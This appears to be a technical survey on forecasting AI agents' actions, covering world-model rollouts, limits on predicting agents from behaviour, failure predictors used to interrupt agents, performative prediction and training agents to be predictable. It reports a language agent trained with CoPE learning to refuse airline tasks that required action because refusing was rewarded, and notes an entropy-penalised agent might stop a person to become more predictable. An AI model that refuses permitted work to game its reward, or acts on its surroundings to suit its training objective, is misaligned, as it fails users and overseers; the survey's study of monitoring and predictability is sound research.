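As in the main experiment, the plans and the rollouts come from different agents. If DRC makes more close decisions than MuZero, a given error in the predicted board will change DRC's simulated actions more often. The researchers also trained only one agent per algorithm in these settings, compared with three in the main experiment, so an apparent difference between algorithms could be due to the individual agents.

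A cleaner experiment would keep the original game and the trained agents, and make only the forecaster's copy of the world model less accurate. One could then forecast a single planning agent's actions in two ways, by reading its plan and by simulating the agent in increasingly inaccurate copies, and find the point at which the plan gives the better forecast. The published result makes it plausible that such a point exists, and the best evidence comes from the small-model setting. The result doesn't show how accurate a world model has to be before rollouts are worth using.

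### Shorter rollouts

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short rollouts among the usual remedies for model error, along with estimating the model's uncertainty and predicting in a compressed state space. Shorter rollouts work because the error in both formulas grows with the number of steps. With $e=0.02$, cutting a rollout from 50 steps to 5 reduces the largest possible distance from 64% to 10%.

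A developer who uses rollouts to train an agent can choose their length, but a forecaster often can't, because the horizon depends on the question. A five-step simulation doesn't show where a robot will be in 50 steps. One compromise would be to simulate five steps and give the result to a predictor trained on recorded behaviour, which would forecast the other 45, but this would again require recordings of the agent.

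A rollout can be stopped when it reaches states unlike those the model was trained on, rather than after a fixed number of steps. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several models and ends the rollout when the largest difference between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. Without this rule, the method did worse than the original policy on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. That experiment used the models to search for better actions, and such a search tends to select actions whose value a faulty model overestimates, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls model exploitation. Simulating a fixed policy involves no such search, so the same model errors should affect a forecast less.

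Training several models takes several times as much computation as training one. The models may also agree and all be wrong, for example if their training recordings never included a closed door. Stopping a rollout leaves the forecaster with no answer in the least familiar situations. If these are only 5% of all situations but include half of the robot's accidents, the remaining forecasts will look accurate even though the forecaster has no forecast for half of the accidents.

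Rollouts can also be limited to important moments. In *WISE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with short simulated futures and ran the simulation only when a small network classified the robot's situation as important, such as close contact with an object. Compared with simulating at every opportunity, this cut the number of simulated situations by about 80% and computing time by 77%, and the robots succeeded 68.3% of the time instead of 60.4%. This result is about training, but a forecaster could similarly simulate a robot near junctions and not in the middle of a corridor. This requires an extra network, which can overlook an important moment.

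### Predicting several steps at once

A model can avoid compounding its errors by predicting the state several steps ahead directly, without using its own earlier predictions as input. The model in *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes the current state and a list of actions and predicts the final state in one pass. But in training it has to learn the combined effect of up to 100 steps, which is harder than learning the effect of one.

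They compared it with MoSim, a physics-based model that predicts one step at a time, and ADM, which processes the actions in order and whose developers trained it on at most three steps. The table gives the mean squared error for the Cheetah, a simulated running robot, on recordings made mostly with a skilled policy.

| Steps ahead | Direct model | MoSim | ADM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
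| 16 | 0.29 | 1.82 | 17.40 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 11.00 | 25.61 |
| 200 | 1.38 | Failed | 34.08 |

The direct model wasn't always better. On recordings of random actions, MoSim was more accurate at 200 steps (0.32 against 0.51). On the Walker, another robot, ADM was more accurate one step ahead. ADM also improved a great deal when Li and colleagues retrained it on long horizons. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the distant target rather than from the direct design.

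The direct model needs the list of future actions as input, but those actions are what the forecaster is trying to find. The forecaster can instead build the list one action at a time. The model predicts the state after the current action, and the policy picks the next action from that state. The model then returns to the real starting state and predicts two steps ahead using both actions, the policy picks a third action, and so on. Because every prediction starts from the real state, an error in one predicted state can affect later ones only by changing an action, which many small errors won't do.

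A direct model that predicts each future step separately works best in a deterministic environment. If a door is open on 70% of days, separate predictions for steps 2 and 3 might show it open at one step and closed at the other, and the simulated agent would react to a door that keeps changing. A one-step model avoids this by carrying the door's position forward in its predicted state. A direct model would have to generate all the steps jointly to stay consistent, which is harder to learn.

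Another option is to keep the one-step model but train it on longer rollouts. Bhand and Joshi penalized the model when its rollout, at up to 20 steps, differed from the states it computes from the real recording. On videos of drifting handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the 20-step stretching factor from 4.96 to 1.01 and halved the prediction error. For the pendulum, the factor fell from 2.51 to 1.74. For the pole on a cart, it stayed around 3, although the prediction error fell. The penalty helped most on videos in which no agent acts, so forecasts of agents may not improve as much. Training also takes longer, because the model must produce 20 steps for each example.

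### Models that can represent chance

When the environment is random, a deterministic model has an error that training cannot remove. In the Sokoban setting where 25% of moves fail, any single predicted board is at least 0.25 away from the true distribution of next boards. A stochastic model, which gives probabilities for the next state or samples one, can reduce this distance to zero. Sampling can also show the simulated agent one clear board at a time, like those it was trained on, instead of a blurred mixture.

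A stochastic model may be only slightly better than a deterministic one at predicting exact sequences. On the path that turns at every step, a perfect stochastic model would be right 24% of the time, the same as the deterministic model that always predicts the move will succeed. The stochastic model's probabilities would be better, because the deterministic model assigns zero probability to the sequences that occur in the other 76% of cases, which makes its log loss infinite.

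Stochastic models need many rollouts per forecast, and they must produce accurate probabilities as well as accurate boards. Their forecasts can also mix up randomness in the environment with uncertainty from limited training data. A model trained on only three examples of a door might predict that it is open in some rollouts and closed in others, even if the door never moves. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem for simulations that switch at random between several learned models. The differences between the models add to the real randomness, so the predicted futures spread too widely, and the excess grows along the rollout. The paper's method, Infoprop, estimates and removes the spread that comes from the models' uncertainty, tracks how much that uncertainty has corrupted the rollout, and stops the rollout once the corruption is too great. A forecaster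 would get more realistic probabilities, but would have to train several models and, again, would get no forecast in some situations.

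## Forecasts in new situations, and forecasts that are acted on

A predictor trained on recordings can forecast every recorded situation correctly and still fail in a new one. Suppose each door in a building has a lamp above it that is lit whenever the door is open. One delivery robot turns left when it sees an open door, and another turns left when it sees a lit lamp. While the lamps work, the two robots leave identical logs, and a predictor trained on either log can forecast both robots perfectly. Then a bulb burns out above an open door. The first robot turns left and the second turns right. The predictor has the same training data and the same input for both robots, so it makes the same forecast for both and is wrong about one of them.

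Testing the predictor on held-out episodes wouldn't reveal the problem, because those episodes come from the same building. More recordings with working lamps wouldn't help either. Anyone who knows a robot's policy can still fully predict what it will do at the broken lamp, but the log doesn't show which of the two policies the robot has.

### What behaviour shows about choices elsewhere

An observer can sometimes predict more about an agent by assuming that it chooses its actions for a reason. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much more in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent picks whichever decision has the highest expected utility in its world model. This world model is a structural causal model, which computes each variable from other variables and hidden random factors, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone set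 a variable by hand. The agent doesn't need to contain such a model, as long as it behaves as if it did.

They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. This is plausible for an agent that learned there by trial and error.

The observer sees only behaviour: the situations, the decisions and the results, including the utility. The recordings must include every decision at least occasionally, so recordings of an agent that always takes its preferred action don't qualify.

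The final case is an environment shift that the agent knows about. In the simplest version, someone sets a variable to a known value. A fixed policy can account for the shift only if it receives information about it as an input.

Many models may fit the recordings but differ in the shifted environment. The observer can rule out a decision if it is not the best choice in any model that fits. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

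Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure variable $Z$ also affects the outcome. Patients belong to five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone. The table shows the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, in the record and in two models that fit it.

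| Patient type | $Z$ on record | Outcomes on record | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bad, good | Bad, good | Bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | Bad, good | Bad, bad | Good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | Good, bad | Bad, good | Good, bad |
| 4 | 1 | Good, good | Good, good | Good, good |
| 5 | 0 | Bad, bad | Bad, good | Good, bad |

In the recorded data, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. In model A, treatment 1 works for 80% with the drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with this model would keep choosing treatment 1. In model B, treatment 1 works for 40% with the drug and treatment 0 for 80%, so an AI with this model would switch to treatment 0. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

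The general bound follows from the rows that don't change. Types 1 and 4 already had $Z=1$, so the drug makes no difference to them and their recorded outcomes still apply. For the other types, the record doesn't show what would happen at $Z=1$. Let $q_d$ be the share of cases in which the variable already had its new value when the agent took decision $d$, and let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the shift, the agent's model must give $d$ an expected utility between $q_dm_d$ and $q_dm_d+1-q_d$. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

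$$q_d m_d\;>\;q_{d^*}m_{d^*}+1-q_{d^*}.$$

In words, the worst case for $d$ has to be better than the best case for $d^*$. (The full theorem also covers agents that receive information about the individual case before they decide.)

For the medical AI, treatment 1 has a range of 0.4 to 1 and treatment 0 a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 could range from $-0.4$ to $0.8$, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had $Z=1$, and that treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 40%. Treatment 1 would then score at least 0.72 and treatment 0 at most 0.46, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

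If $q$ is the same for every decision, the condition becomes $m_d-m_{d^*}>(1-q)/q$. The left side can't exceed 1, so the observer can rule something out only if $q$ is above one half. The "new" value must therefore have been in place in most of the recorded cases, so the guarantee covers only mildly new situations.

Recordings from several environments can narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no recordings can rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what.

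Relaxing the other assumptions widens the ranges. If the agent's model may differ from the recorded probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the worst case for treatment 1's advantage falls from $-0.4$ to about $-0.6$. (Bellot and colleagues estimated $-0.55$ by random sampling, which can miss the extreme.) If the agent ignores differences in utility smaller than $\lambda$, the observer can rule out a decision only when another's worst case exceeds its best case by more than $\lambda$. If the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the recorded utility, the observer again can't rule out anything.

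These limits allow for every model that fits the recordings, however contrived. A forecaster who knew which models training tends to produce could make better predictions, but that knowledge would have to come from studying other agents.

### Running the policy or reading its inner state

An observer who can run the policy can test it in the new situation instead of inferring its choice from old behaviour. They can give the medical AI a file that mentions the second drug and see which treatment it picks, or show each delivery robot an image of an open door under a dark lamp. The observer then doesn't need to assume that the agent maximises utility or is grounded.

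This shows only how the policy responds to an input that the observer thought of and could produce. To forecast several steps by running the policy, the observer also needs a world model, whose training data may not include the new situation either. If every open door in that data had a lit lamp, the next predicted image might show the lamp lit again, and the second robot would then turn left in the simulation but right in the building.

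World models perform badly under such changes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that even modest shifts away from the training data considerably worsened planning with current models. In its test on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, prediction errors grew with the shift, but their size was a poor guide to which plans would fail, because the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Predicting several steps at once limits the accumulation of errors in a rollout but, as *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) points out, doesn't directly address how unreliable the predictions themselves are.

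Reading the inner state helps if the agent has an explicit world model, because the observer can query that model about the second drug and see whether it resembles A or B. If the agent has no separate model, the observer would have to rely on probes, which were trained on activations from familiar situations and may misread activations in new ones.

Some policies reveal a model of the environment when an observer questions them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept a goal as input and can achieve long sequences of sub-goals. The observer offers the agent two incompatible goals and asks it to achieve either one. Its choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together reveal the probability $P$ of a given transition. If the agent can handle sequences of $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success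 is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a door is open with probability 0.7, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and $n=50$ reveals that probability to within 10 percentage points, and an agent with the same $\delta$ and $n=500$ reveals it to within 3. So for such agents, a copy of the policy also contains the environment probabilities used in an action forecast.

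With $n=50$, the theorem's possible error for a transition with a probability of 1% is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability, so the agent may never have learned about rare events. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent and the environment doesn't change. A delivery robot that can't take different goals as input can't answer the questions.

### Interrupting the agent

Chung and colleagues suggest that people could use forecasts to interrupt a deployed agent as a last resort. They warn that a false alarm may lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything unsafe. When unsafe actions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the predictor is good.

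Suppose an unsafe event is coming in 1% of situations. The predictor detects 90% of these events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other situations. In 10,000 situations there are 100 events, of which it detects 90. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 situations. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90+495}=15\%.$$

If half of the situations in a test set led to the event, 95% of the same predictor's alarms would be right. To make half of its alarms right at the event's true rate of 1%, the developers would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

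A predictor whose alarms are right 15% of the time may still be useful. It raises 5.5 false alarms for every correct one, so interrupting the agent is worthwhile if preventing one event does more good than 5.5 needless stops do harm. Braking a car gently for a second may meet that standard, while shutting down a robot until a technician arrives may not. But needless stops add up when the predictor runs continuously. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an agent that does nothing unsafe has a 64% chance of being interrupted at least once over 20 independent forecasts.

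An interruption can also turn a success into a failure. Suppose a share $f$ of runs would fail without interruptions. If interrupting rescues a share $r$ of those and breaks a share $b$ of the others, the success rate changes by

$$fr-(1-f)b,$$

which is positive only if $f>b/(r+b)$. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this on agents built on language models. They trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and showed the agent a warning.

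On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step research questions, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interruptions and 35% to 39% with them. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 points. Interruptions helped a little on household tasks in ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a trial there with the agent Qwen-3-8B, 89% of runs failed without interruptions. Interrupting made about 12% of these runs succeed, but made about 56% of the otherwise successful runs fail. At those rates, interruptions help overall if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail, as was the case here. In the full test, they raised the success rate by 2.8 points at best.

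Better forecasts would have helped only slightly. On HotPotQA, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by an estimated 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the predictor's interruptions, and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Most of the drop seems to have come from interrupting at all. These agents had to carry on after each interruption, though. An interruption can work without the agent recovering if stopping is enough to prevent harm, as when a car brakes at a red light.

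### What interruptions do to the data

Suppose an operator stops the agent at each of the 585 alarms and so prevents all 90 detected events. The log will then contain only the 10 events the predictor missed. Someone who scored the predictor on this log would conclude that every alarm was false and that it had detected no events.

Retraining on the log would be worse. The 90 dangerous situations now carry the label "no event", so the new predictor learns to classify them as safe and stops warning about them. If the operator relies on it, the number of events rises from 10 to about 100. Those events enter the next log, the next predictor learns to warn again, and the cycle repeats.

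This is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in some US school districts, which predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the forecasts look wrong. The survey distinguishes two aims for retraining. A predictor is performatively stable if retraining it on data collected after its deployment leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would do better when each is judged on the data that follow its own deployment.

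One remedy is to forecast separately what will happen if nobody interrupts and what will happen if somebody does. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome. But the first forecast needs data from cases in which nobody interrupted. If the operator ignored a random tenth of the alarms, about 58 would go unanswered and 9 events would follow, which would reveal the true figure of 15%. Ignoring alarms may be acceptable for minor events or in a simulator, but hardly for cars running red lights.

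### When the agent sees the forecast

Suppose a screen at the junction shows a forecast of which way the delivery robot will turn, and the robot's policy is to read the screen and turn the other way. This policy is fixed and deterministic, so an observer who sees the screen and keeps their own forecast private will always be right, even though the displayed forecast is always wrong.

This doesn't contradict the predictability ceiling, because the proof assumed that the forecast has no effect on what happens. If the agent sees the forecast, the best accuracy from an input $x$ is instead

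$$\max_y P(y\mid x,\ \text{forecast } y \text{ shown}),$$

which is 0 for this robot and 1 for a robot that does whatever the screen says. A forecaster with a simulation can look for a forecast that comes true by showing each candidate to the simulated agent and checking whether the agent then does what it predicts. With 1,024 possible sequences this is feasible, although there may be no such forecast to find.

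Showing a probability can work even when naming an action fails. Let $g(p)$ be the probability that the robot turns left after the screen shows a probability $p$ of a left turn. The forecast is correct if $g(p)=p$. For example, if $g(p)=0.9-0.5p$, the screen should show 60%. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, replied in 1954 that a correct forecast always exists under certain conditions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that $g$ has to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in behaviour.

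An operator who intervenes above a fixed threshold causes such a jump. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives an example in which an event is 1 percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and 1 point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a value just above it will be right on average, but these forecasts don't distinguish cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't, and their average squared error is about 0.25. A constant forecast of 0% would be off by 1 point and have an average squared error of 0.01.

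But a constant forecast of 100% has the same error of 0.01, and the event then happens 99% of the time instead of 1%. If the event is an accident, judging forecasts only on accuracy does not favor the one that prevents it.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Proper scoring rules, such as log loss, normally reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that they generally stop doing so when the forecast can influence the outcome. If there are two outcomes and the influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a correct forecast. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Changing the rule could therefore work for a yes-or-no event forecast but not for a forecast of five Sokoban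 moves.

The warnings in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment come close to a practical test, since the agents could read a forecast of their own failure. On HotPotQA, the warnings didn't raise any agent's average success rate. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own language model reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate further, from 37% to 25%. The agents did worse after reading the forecast, but nothing suggests that they were trying to defy it.

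An agent that does not see a forecast cannot react to it directly, but the forecast can still affect the agent through other people. For example, drivers who see a forecast that a self-driving car will turn left might make room for it, and the car might then turn left because there is room.

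## Training the agent to be predictable

A predictor added after training can be only as accurate as the finished policy's predictability allows. Developers who still control the training can change that limit by changing the policy.

Suppose the delivery robot finishes its trip in 20 seconds if it turns left through the open door, and in 30 seconds if it turns right. The door is open on 70% of days, so a robot that uses it whenever possible averages 23 seconds, and an observer who can't see the door can forecast its turn with at most 70% accuracy. Anyone can forecast the turn of a robot that always goes right, but its trips take 30 seconds, 7 seconds longer than that average. If both routes took 30 seconds, being predictable wouldn't slow the robot down, but ordinary training would give it no reason to stick to one route.

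### Penalising entropy

Jarne Ornia and colleagues turn the entropy rate, their per-step measure of how unpredictable an agent's states are, into a training penalty. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), makes the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_t\Big]-k\,\bar h^\pi,$$

where $\bar h^\pi$ is the entropy rate of policy $\pi$ and $k$ sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability.

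The entropy rate includes the randomness of the policy's own choices, but standard learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the state and the action. The researchers therefore penalise only the entropy that remains once the action is known,

$$s(x,u)=-\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y).$$

Let $\bar h_s^\pi$ be the long-run average of this surrogate, which matches the true entropy rate for deterministic policies and never exceeds it for others. Some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ has the lowest surrogate of all, so for every policy $\pi$

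$$\bar h^{\hat\pi}=\bar h_s^{\hat\pi}\le\bar h_s^{\pi}\le\bar h^{\pi}.$$

The policy $\hat\pi$ therefore also has the lowest true entropy rate. To compute the penalty, the agent learns a world model alongside its policy, and the error in the penalty goes to zero as the model's error goes to zero. In continuous tasks, the model predicts the average next state, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between that prediction and the actual next state, so the agent learns to stay where its model predicts well.

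For a deterministic policy, a low entropy rate also guarantees good action forecasts, because the actions follow from the states and so can't be harder to predict than the states. An observer who sees the full state has on average at most $L\bar h$ bits of uncertainty about the next $L$ actions, so the ceiling on forecast accuracy is at least $2^{-L\bar h}$. At 0.1 bits per step, the ceiling for five actions is at least 71%. This guarantee requires a finite set of states, because with continuous states the entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative.

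The researchers built two small grid worlds in which the agent could avoid randomness. In one, part of the floor was slippery and could spin the agent in a random direction. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, crossed it, while PARL agents consistently walked around it. In the other, moving obstacles were in the way, and the agent could stop them by pressing a switch, which slightly reduced its reward. PARL agents learned to press the switch first.

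The switch result follows from penalising the entropy of the whole state, which includes things other than the agent. A delivery robot that sees the door but always turns right would incur the same penalty for the door's randomness as one that reacts to the door. It could avoid the penalty only by taking a route without doors or propping the door open. Stopping a mechanical obstacle may be fine, but developers would have to forbid the robot from stopping a person to become more predictable.

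The researchers varied $k$ on simulated walking and running robots and measured the return (total reward per episode) and the entropy rate. The table shows results for policies that always take their average action.

| Penalty weight $k$ | Walker: return | Walker: entropy | Ant: return | Ant: entropy | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
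| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

The entropy here is the average logarithm of the model's squared error, so HalfCheetah's fall from 0.82 to −0.97 means its typical squared error shrank to about a sixth. The researchers call the returns near-optimal, depending on the weight $k$. That is fair for the smallest weight, where the differences in return are far smaller than the spread between runs. At $k=0.5$, Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their return. Ant's episodes grew longer while its return fell, so it probably stayed upright and barely moved, which would make it very predictable.

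These scores also come from each agent's own model and cover one step at a time, so they don't measure how often an outside observer would correctly forecast five actions.

### Limiting the information a policy uses

A policy can also become more predictable by using less of what it observes. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, set a limit on the number of bits the policy may take from its observations in an episode. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state $s_t$ into an internal representation $z_t$, and the policy sees only $z_t$. A model $m$ predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The agent's reward becomes

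$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

On average, the bracket is minus the number of bits the new observation adds to the model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. Training adjusts $\lambda$ until the agent stays within its limit. The agent can use fewer bits by ignoring details, by predicting better, or by going where there is less to notice. On a crowded road, for example, it would keep a larger distance and not overtake, because overtaking requires close attention to the other cars.

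The robot that always uses the open door needs 0.88 bits per trip, which is the entropy of which door is open, while the robot that always turns right needs none, even when it can see the open door. The number of bits therefore depends on the information the policy uses, whereas PARL's penalty depends on what happens around the agent.

But using fewer bits can make actions harder to forecast. Suppose the robot has to turn right when the door is closed, and training penalizes each bit as much as a 5-second delay. The best policy is then to turn right at random one time in seven when the door is open. The average trip takes 24 seconds instead of 23, and the information used drops from 0.88 to 0.56 bits. The robot now turns left on 60% of days, so the best possible accuracy for an observer who can't see the door falls from 70% to 60%. Eysenbach and colleagues use a random encoder, so their method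 allows such policies.

A forecaster can use Eysenbach and colleagues' method to list an agent's future actions without a separate world model. The agent's model predicts the next representation, the policy turns it into an action, and the two steps repeat. Training rewards the agent for going where the model is accurate, so the list should be more accurate than it would be for an ordinary agent. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that, at the same number of bits, their agent earns up to about five times the reward of one trained with a standard information limit, which treats each observation separately.

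Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared PARL with Robust Predictable Control on simulated robots. On Ant, a version of PARL earned a return of 6,173 with an entropy rate of −0.70. Robust Predictable Control earned 5,640 with a 5-bit setting and 2,084 with a 2-bit setting, and its entropy rate was close to 1.9 with both. On Hopper, the best returns of the two methods were almost equal, but PARL's entropy rate was again much lower. The researchers call the comparison qualitative because only PARL trains on the entropy rate. They also replaced the encoder in Robust Predictable Control with one that passes the state through unchanged, which removes much of the method's ability to discard details. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method makes an agent's actions easier to forecast.

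### Committing to a plan

An agent can also announce its next actions and then stick to them. Coad, Ault and colleagues, in *A Framework for Predictable Actor-Critic Control* (2022), let the agent abandon its plan only when following it would reduce its performance too much.

The agent makes a plan by running its policy in a learned world model and listing the actions. After each real step, it checks the rest of the list. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its normal policy $\pi$ afterwards. The agent keeps a planned action $a^p$ as long as

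$$Q^\pi(s,a^p)+e\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $e$ is the loss it will tolerate. It then uses the world model to predict the next state and checks the next planned action there. At the first action that fails the test, it discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from that point.

The total cost of keeping plans has a limit. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward of the normal policy from state $s$, and $V^p(s)$ that of the agent that keeps its plans. The test guarantees that

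$$V^\pi(s)\;\le\;Q^\pi(s,a^p)+e\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]+e.$$

The same inequality holds at the next state $s'$, where it adds at most $\gamma e$, and at the one after that, where it adds at most $\gamma^2e$. Continuing in this way gives

$$V^\pi(s)-V^p(s)\;\le\;e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.98$, the value used in the experiments, the limit is $50e$. An agent that tolerates a loss of 1 point at each decision could lose up to 50 points overall. The proof assumes that the agent knows its $Q$ values exactly, although in practice it only estimates them.

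Suppose the delivery robot takes its plan from a single rollout, and so announces "left" on 70% of days and "right" on 30%. If it tolerates no loss of time, it does what it announced on 58% of days. If it tolerates a loss of 10 seconds, it also follows through on an announced right turn when it finds the door open. This raises the share of days to 79% and the average trip from 23 to 25.1 seconds. The robot still has to abandon an announced left turn when the door is closed. Always announcing "right" would avoid this, but the method doesn't select plans for being easy to keep.

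In LunarLander, Walker and Hopper, the agents forecast an average of 12, 5 and 4 actions respectively, with little or no loss of performance. In Cheetah and Humanoid, they forecast only 3 and 2 actions and lost about 22% of their performance. Coad and colleagues suspect that these two robots are harder to model because their states have more variables.

The researchers calculated the forecast lengths in hindsight, by counting how far ahead the agent had fixed each action it took. An action chosen at the last moment counts as 1, so Humanoid's average of 2 means about one step of notice. An observer who reads a plan of 12 actions doesn't know how many of them the agent will keep. After a break, the plan starts short and grows by one action per step, so the observer gets the least notice just after a surprise.

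The measured losses stayed within the theoretical limit on average, but this is weak evidence at larger tolerances. Coad and colleagues express the tolerance $e$ as a share of the performance gap between a random agent and a trained one, and at 2% the limit already allows the agent to lose the whole gap. They also tried applying the commitment rule during training. With a tolerance of 10%, the Humanoid agent never became better than random, so it seems safer to train the agent first and add commitments later.

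### Learning to act and forecast together

*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* describes CoPE, a method in which a language agent forecasts its own next actions during training. CoPE adds a forecasting loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, and both update the same weights. After deployment, the agent acts one step at a time without these forecasts.

CoPE learns its forecasts only from successful runs. If $h$ is the history so far and $y$ a sequence of next actions, the forecasts that minimise the loss are therefore

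$$P(y\mid h,\text{success})\;\propto\;P(y\mid h)\,P(\text{success}\mid h,y).$$

An ordinary action forecast is $P(y\mid h)$ alone. Suppose that in 100 runs, an agent follows plan A 60 times and succeeds in 12 of them, and follows plan B 40 times and succeeds in 36. A forecaster trained only on the successful runs gives plan B a probability of 75%. If it always predicts plan B, it will be right in 40% of all runs, whereas always predicting plan A would be right in 60%.

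The difference is a bigger problem when the forecasts are used as warnings. If an agent deletes a needed file in 5% of runs and always fails its task as a result, no successful run contains the deletion, so the forecaster would learn to give the deletion a probability of zero.

The researchers left out failures because, when they trained the forecasts on all runs, the shared model also learned to imitate its own failures, and its reward dropped to zero within a few training steps. An observer who wants to know what the agent will do, including its mistakes, would do better with a separate predictor.

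Learning only from successes can also distort how the agent acts. CoPE raised the success rate from 64.5% to 72.5% on a set of science tasks and from 17.5% to 29.4% on retail customer-service tasks, but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.2% on airline customer-service tasks. In 38% of the airline tasks, the correct outcome was an unchanged database, so an agent that refused the request got full reward. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52% of these tasks and 8.9% of the others. At those rates, almost 80% of the successful runs come from tasks where refusing is enough, and training with CoPE led the agent to also refuse tasks that required action.

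CoPE worked best when it forecast two actions beyond the current one. Forecasting four worked slightly less well, which the researchers attribute to later actions depending on observations that the forecast can't include. They evaluated task success, so their results don't show whether training made the agent easier to forecast. The loss doesn't penalise the agent for choosing an action that differs from its forecast. The agent might still become more predictable as a side effect of training, as an airline agent would if it learned to refuse nearly everything.

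### Planning for an observer

An agent with a low entropy rate is predictable to someone who has learned its habits, but it may still surprise a newcomer. For example, a robot that makes the same odd detour every day has an entropy rate of zero, but a visitor won't expect the detour the first time.

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, have the agent plan around what a particular observer expects. The observer sees the agent only in some places, and assumes that it is heading for its goal by a shortest path with occasional mistakes. From each sighting, and from each step without one, the observer updates the probabilities of where the agent is. The observer then bets on the agent's most probable next action and chooses at random if several are tied. The agent, which knows everything the observer has seen, gets the reward

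$$R=P(\text{the observer bets on the agent's action})-1.$$

The reward is 0 in a corridor, where only one direction makes sense, and −0.5 for either move at a spot in an open room where "up" and "right" are equally good. This gives the agent a reason to avoid open rooms and to let itself be seen early.

In a maze made mostly of hidden corridors, the agent did this by passing through a visible square near the start. Its total score, including a small penalty for each move, was −1.61, compared with −3.41 for an agent that took a shortest path. Movement accounted for 0.13 of the penalty in both cases, so the agent didn't travel noticeably further. The observer therefore made about 1.5 wrong guesses instead of 3.3, counting later ones slightly less.

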